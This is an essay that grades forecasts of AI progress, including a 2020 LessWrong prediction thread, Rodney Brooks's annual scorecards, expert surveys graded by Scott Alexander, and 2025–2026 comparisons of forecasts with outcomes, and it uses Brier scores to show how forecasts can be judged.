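Around New Year 2020, LessWrong users posted predictions for the coming decade in *2020′s Prediction Thread*. The user who started it gave a 94% chance that nobody would create "high-level AGI" by 2030, meaning a single system that can do nearly every economically valuable task more cheaply than a human. One commenter gave a 95% chance that there would be no superintelligence by then, and another gave 98% to a similar claim.

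Stating a probability makes it possible to score a forecast. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the predicted thing happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The 94% forecast will score

(0.94 − 1)² = 0.0036 if no such AGI arrives by 2030, and

(0.94 − 0)² = 0.8836 if it does.

A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives. Compared with that, the 94% forecaster has a little to gain and a lot to lose, and can expect to do better only if the true chance of no AGI is above 72%. Forecasters can also expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 80% can expect 0.16 by saying so, which is better than the roughly 0.18 they can expect by saying 94%.

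The question is still open, with just over three years left. Even when it closes, a single score won't show whether 94% was sensible, because unlikely things sometimes happen. One participant pointed out that overconfidence shows up only across many forecasts, since about 94 of every hundred made at 94% should come true. The same user's list will eventually help with this. It includes a 70% forecast that the US Supreme Court would not overturn Roe v. Wade, its 1973 abortion ruling. The court overturned it in 2022, so that forecast scores 0.49.

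Some mistakes in a forecast can be spotted before the outcome is known. The list gave a 97% chance that no language model would write a New York Times bestseller without substantial help. That leaves a 3% chance of such a book but a 6% chance of AGI, even though, as a reply noted, AGI would very likely lead to one.

A forecast that gives only a year, as many do, can't be scored this way. "AGI 2028" could mean a 50% chance by the end of 2028 or a 90% chance. If 2028 ends without AGI, the forecast scores 0.25 on the first reading and 0.81 on the second. Surveys can avoid this problem by asking for probabilities as well as years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes a survey that asks AI researchers for three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers, which gives a probability for every year.

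### Grading one's own predictions

On January 1, 2018, the roboticist and iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. Most are dated "no earlier than" a certain year, some "by" a year, and a few "not in my lifetime", which he takes to mean not before 2050. He leaves the original wording unchanged and colors each date as it comes due, using green for accurate, red for too pessimistic and blue for too optimistic. In his January 2023 review, Brooks (2023) counted 14 greens and one red, and marked a prediction blue for the first time.

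Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concluded that his predictions had held up "pretty well" but had been a little too optimistic overall. Many readers had considered him a pessimist in 2018. The car industry's forecasts were far less accurate. Of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that he had collected from executives, 18 were past their dates, and none had come true.

Brooks's "no earlier than" format helps him, because such a forecast is right whenever nothing happens, and most proposed inventions don't appear in any given year. He partly corrects for this. He had predicted a freeway lane reserved for driverless cars no earlier than 2021, which was technically right, but he later marked the forecast as too optimistic because nobody seemed to be working on such a lane.

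He also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers on it. He thinks large language models fulfilled this prediction, since the paper introducing the transformer came out in 2017. But he admits he had no idea it would be language models, and at the start of 2023 he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. He deserves some credit for the timing, but his wording would have fitted several other technologies.

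Brooks's prediction about driverless taxis is the hardest to grade. In 2018 he said that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he was saying that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this". He still doesn't count it, because remote staff sometimes advise the cars and the choice of stopping places is more limited than with a human driver. He now puts such cases in a category called "hemming and hawing". His objection about remote staff is reasonable, since companies had promised cars that needed no such help. But the 2018 entry doesn't mention remote staff, and passengers can already ride across the city with nobody at the wheel, so "too pessimistic" seems a fairer grade.

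In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) retired his long tables in mid-2026. He judged seven more predictions ahead of their dates and left 19 open. His record mostly covers machines in the physical world, so it is little evidence of how well a skeptic would have done on language models or mathematics.

*Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), by a LessWrong user, gives letter grades by judgment to forecasts that had no probabilities. The 31 grades include 11 As and four Fs, but one of the As is for predicting that the sun would rise. The author gave top marks to the predictions that there would be lawsuits over AI trained on artists' work and that AI would start to replace customer-support staff. Forecasts about what AI could do went worse. The prediction of an AI that could play a randomly chosen computer game by 2023 earned an F, and the prediction of one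 that could fool a random judge in a ten-minute Turing test by the end of 2022 earned a D-minus. The author concluded that AI had moved more slowly than expected.

The author first gave an A to a prediction that someone from the rationalist or effective altruist communities would commit a serious crime to stop AI research. The author lowered the grade to D-plus after commenters replied that the killings cited as evidence had not targeted anyone in AI.

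### Experts, graded twice

In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Scott Alexander graded their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, using the year by which they gave each milestone a 50% chance. The researchers had put six milestones too early and six too late, so he called their overall view of progress "just right". The outcome fell outside their 90% confidence range only for the video game Angry Birds, at which AI had still not beaten the best humans.

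Then he looked at the 2022 survey, which asked a mostly new group the same questions. Nine milestones had come earlier than this group expected, and none had come on time or late. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. The researchers also gave future dates to things AI had already done.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
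| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by Alexander's 2023 grading |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

ChatGPT came out about three months after the 2022 survey and met five milestones that were still unmet when the researchers answered. They had expected those milestones to take four to ten years, and trick questions don't explain the error.

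Alexander suspects that many respondents were choosing a distance that sounded reasonable, such as six years for a problem that seems hard but not hopeless. Someone who always says "six years" will be off by about one year in 2016 about something that happens in 2023, and by about five years if asked again in 2022. The forecast dates would have moved six years later between the surveys if everyone answered this way, and would not have moved if everyone had a fixed date in mind. The median change was three years, halfway between the two. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar habit in forecasts of AGI, which tend to put it 15 to 25 years away whenever people are asked, though the evidence comes from a small dataset.

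The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. In 2016, researchers expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2061, but at every occupation only by 2138. The 2023 survey found a similar gap. Gaps this large suggest that respondents had no settled view of when AGI would arrive.

Alexander's good grade for the 2016 forecasts also depended on when he gave it. By 2023, only the milestones with near dates had come due. The forecast in the last row of the table was still unresolved, and it has since turned out to be wrong by 40 years.

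Skill at forecasting may help more than knowledge of AI, but the evidence is mixed. Alexander cites data on 1,373 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, where the site's forecasts easily beat a simple rule based on how often similar things had happened before. They also beat it on the 56 questions about AI, but by less.

### Too slow since 2025

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

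Todd also underestimated the pace of progress. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion in July. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

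AI progressed faster in mathematics than almost everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, which gives a Brier score of 0.86.

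In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Tetlock and Karger (2025) asked 339 experts an easier question, whether AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The median answer was 60%, which scores 0.16. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave about 81%, which scores 0.04, and another quarter gave only 30%, which scores 0.49. The distant deadline makes all of these forecasts look better than they were, because someone who expected the solution in 2039 gets the same credit as someone who expected it in 2026.

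Todd's comparison tests what people in 2025 expected of the next year or two, so it doesn't vindicate the bold forecasts of 2017 to 2020. The Facebook forecast was for AGI by 2023, and Musk predicted that AI would be vastly smarter than humans by mid-2025. The early forecasters expected AGI too soon, while the later ones underestimated how fast AI would improve. Fast progress in 2026 can improve the odds of a forecast that is still open, such as Kurzweil's 2029, but not of one whose date has passed.

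### Hits, definitions and deadlines

People tend to remember the forecasts that came true. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt's forecast was impressive, but judging him as a forecaster would require checking his other predictions too. Ban wrote about the synthetic-media forecast after image generators had succeeded, while phylliidadev's follow-up is useful partly because it revisits a failed forecast. An archive of failed predictions has the opposite bias. Most r/singularity members joined after 2021, so few readers can remember what else people were predicting in an old thread. The best protection against both biases is a complete, dated list of predictions, like Brooks's.

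Definitions can also loosen after the event. The 2020 LessWrong list gives 55% to "Donald Trump will win re-election", under a heading that covers the years up to 2030. The forecaster surely meant the November 2020 election, which Trump lost, but Trump won in 2024. The forecast scores 0.30 if only the 2020 election counts and 0.20 if the 2024 win counts too. "AGI" leaves much more room for this. In the same thread, a commenter objected that the 94% forecast was really about superintelligence, and the forecaster edited it to be more specific. With the more specific definition, nobody can now declare that forecast wrong just by calling a chatbot AGI. Loosening a definition protects an enthusiast's forecast, and tightening one protects a skeptic's, as Brooks's treatment of Waymo shows.

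Judging a forecast before its deadline is sometimes safe. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not make up 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he could reasonably claim success half a year early. Judging AGI forecasts early is riskier, because a prediction of no AGI by 2030 looks right every year before the deadline unless AGI has already arrived.

AI 2027, the later scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, shows how quickly an early verdict can change. In it, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which was 21 to 33 months away when they published it. At the pace of about 65% that the AI Futures Project measured in February 2026, the same events would take

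21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months to begin and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months to finish,

which means late 2027 to mid-2029. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) went much further. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that this put the speedup from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately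 slow down. This assessment is also early and could change again before the end of 2027.
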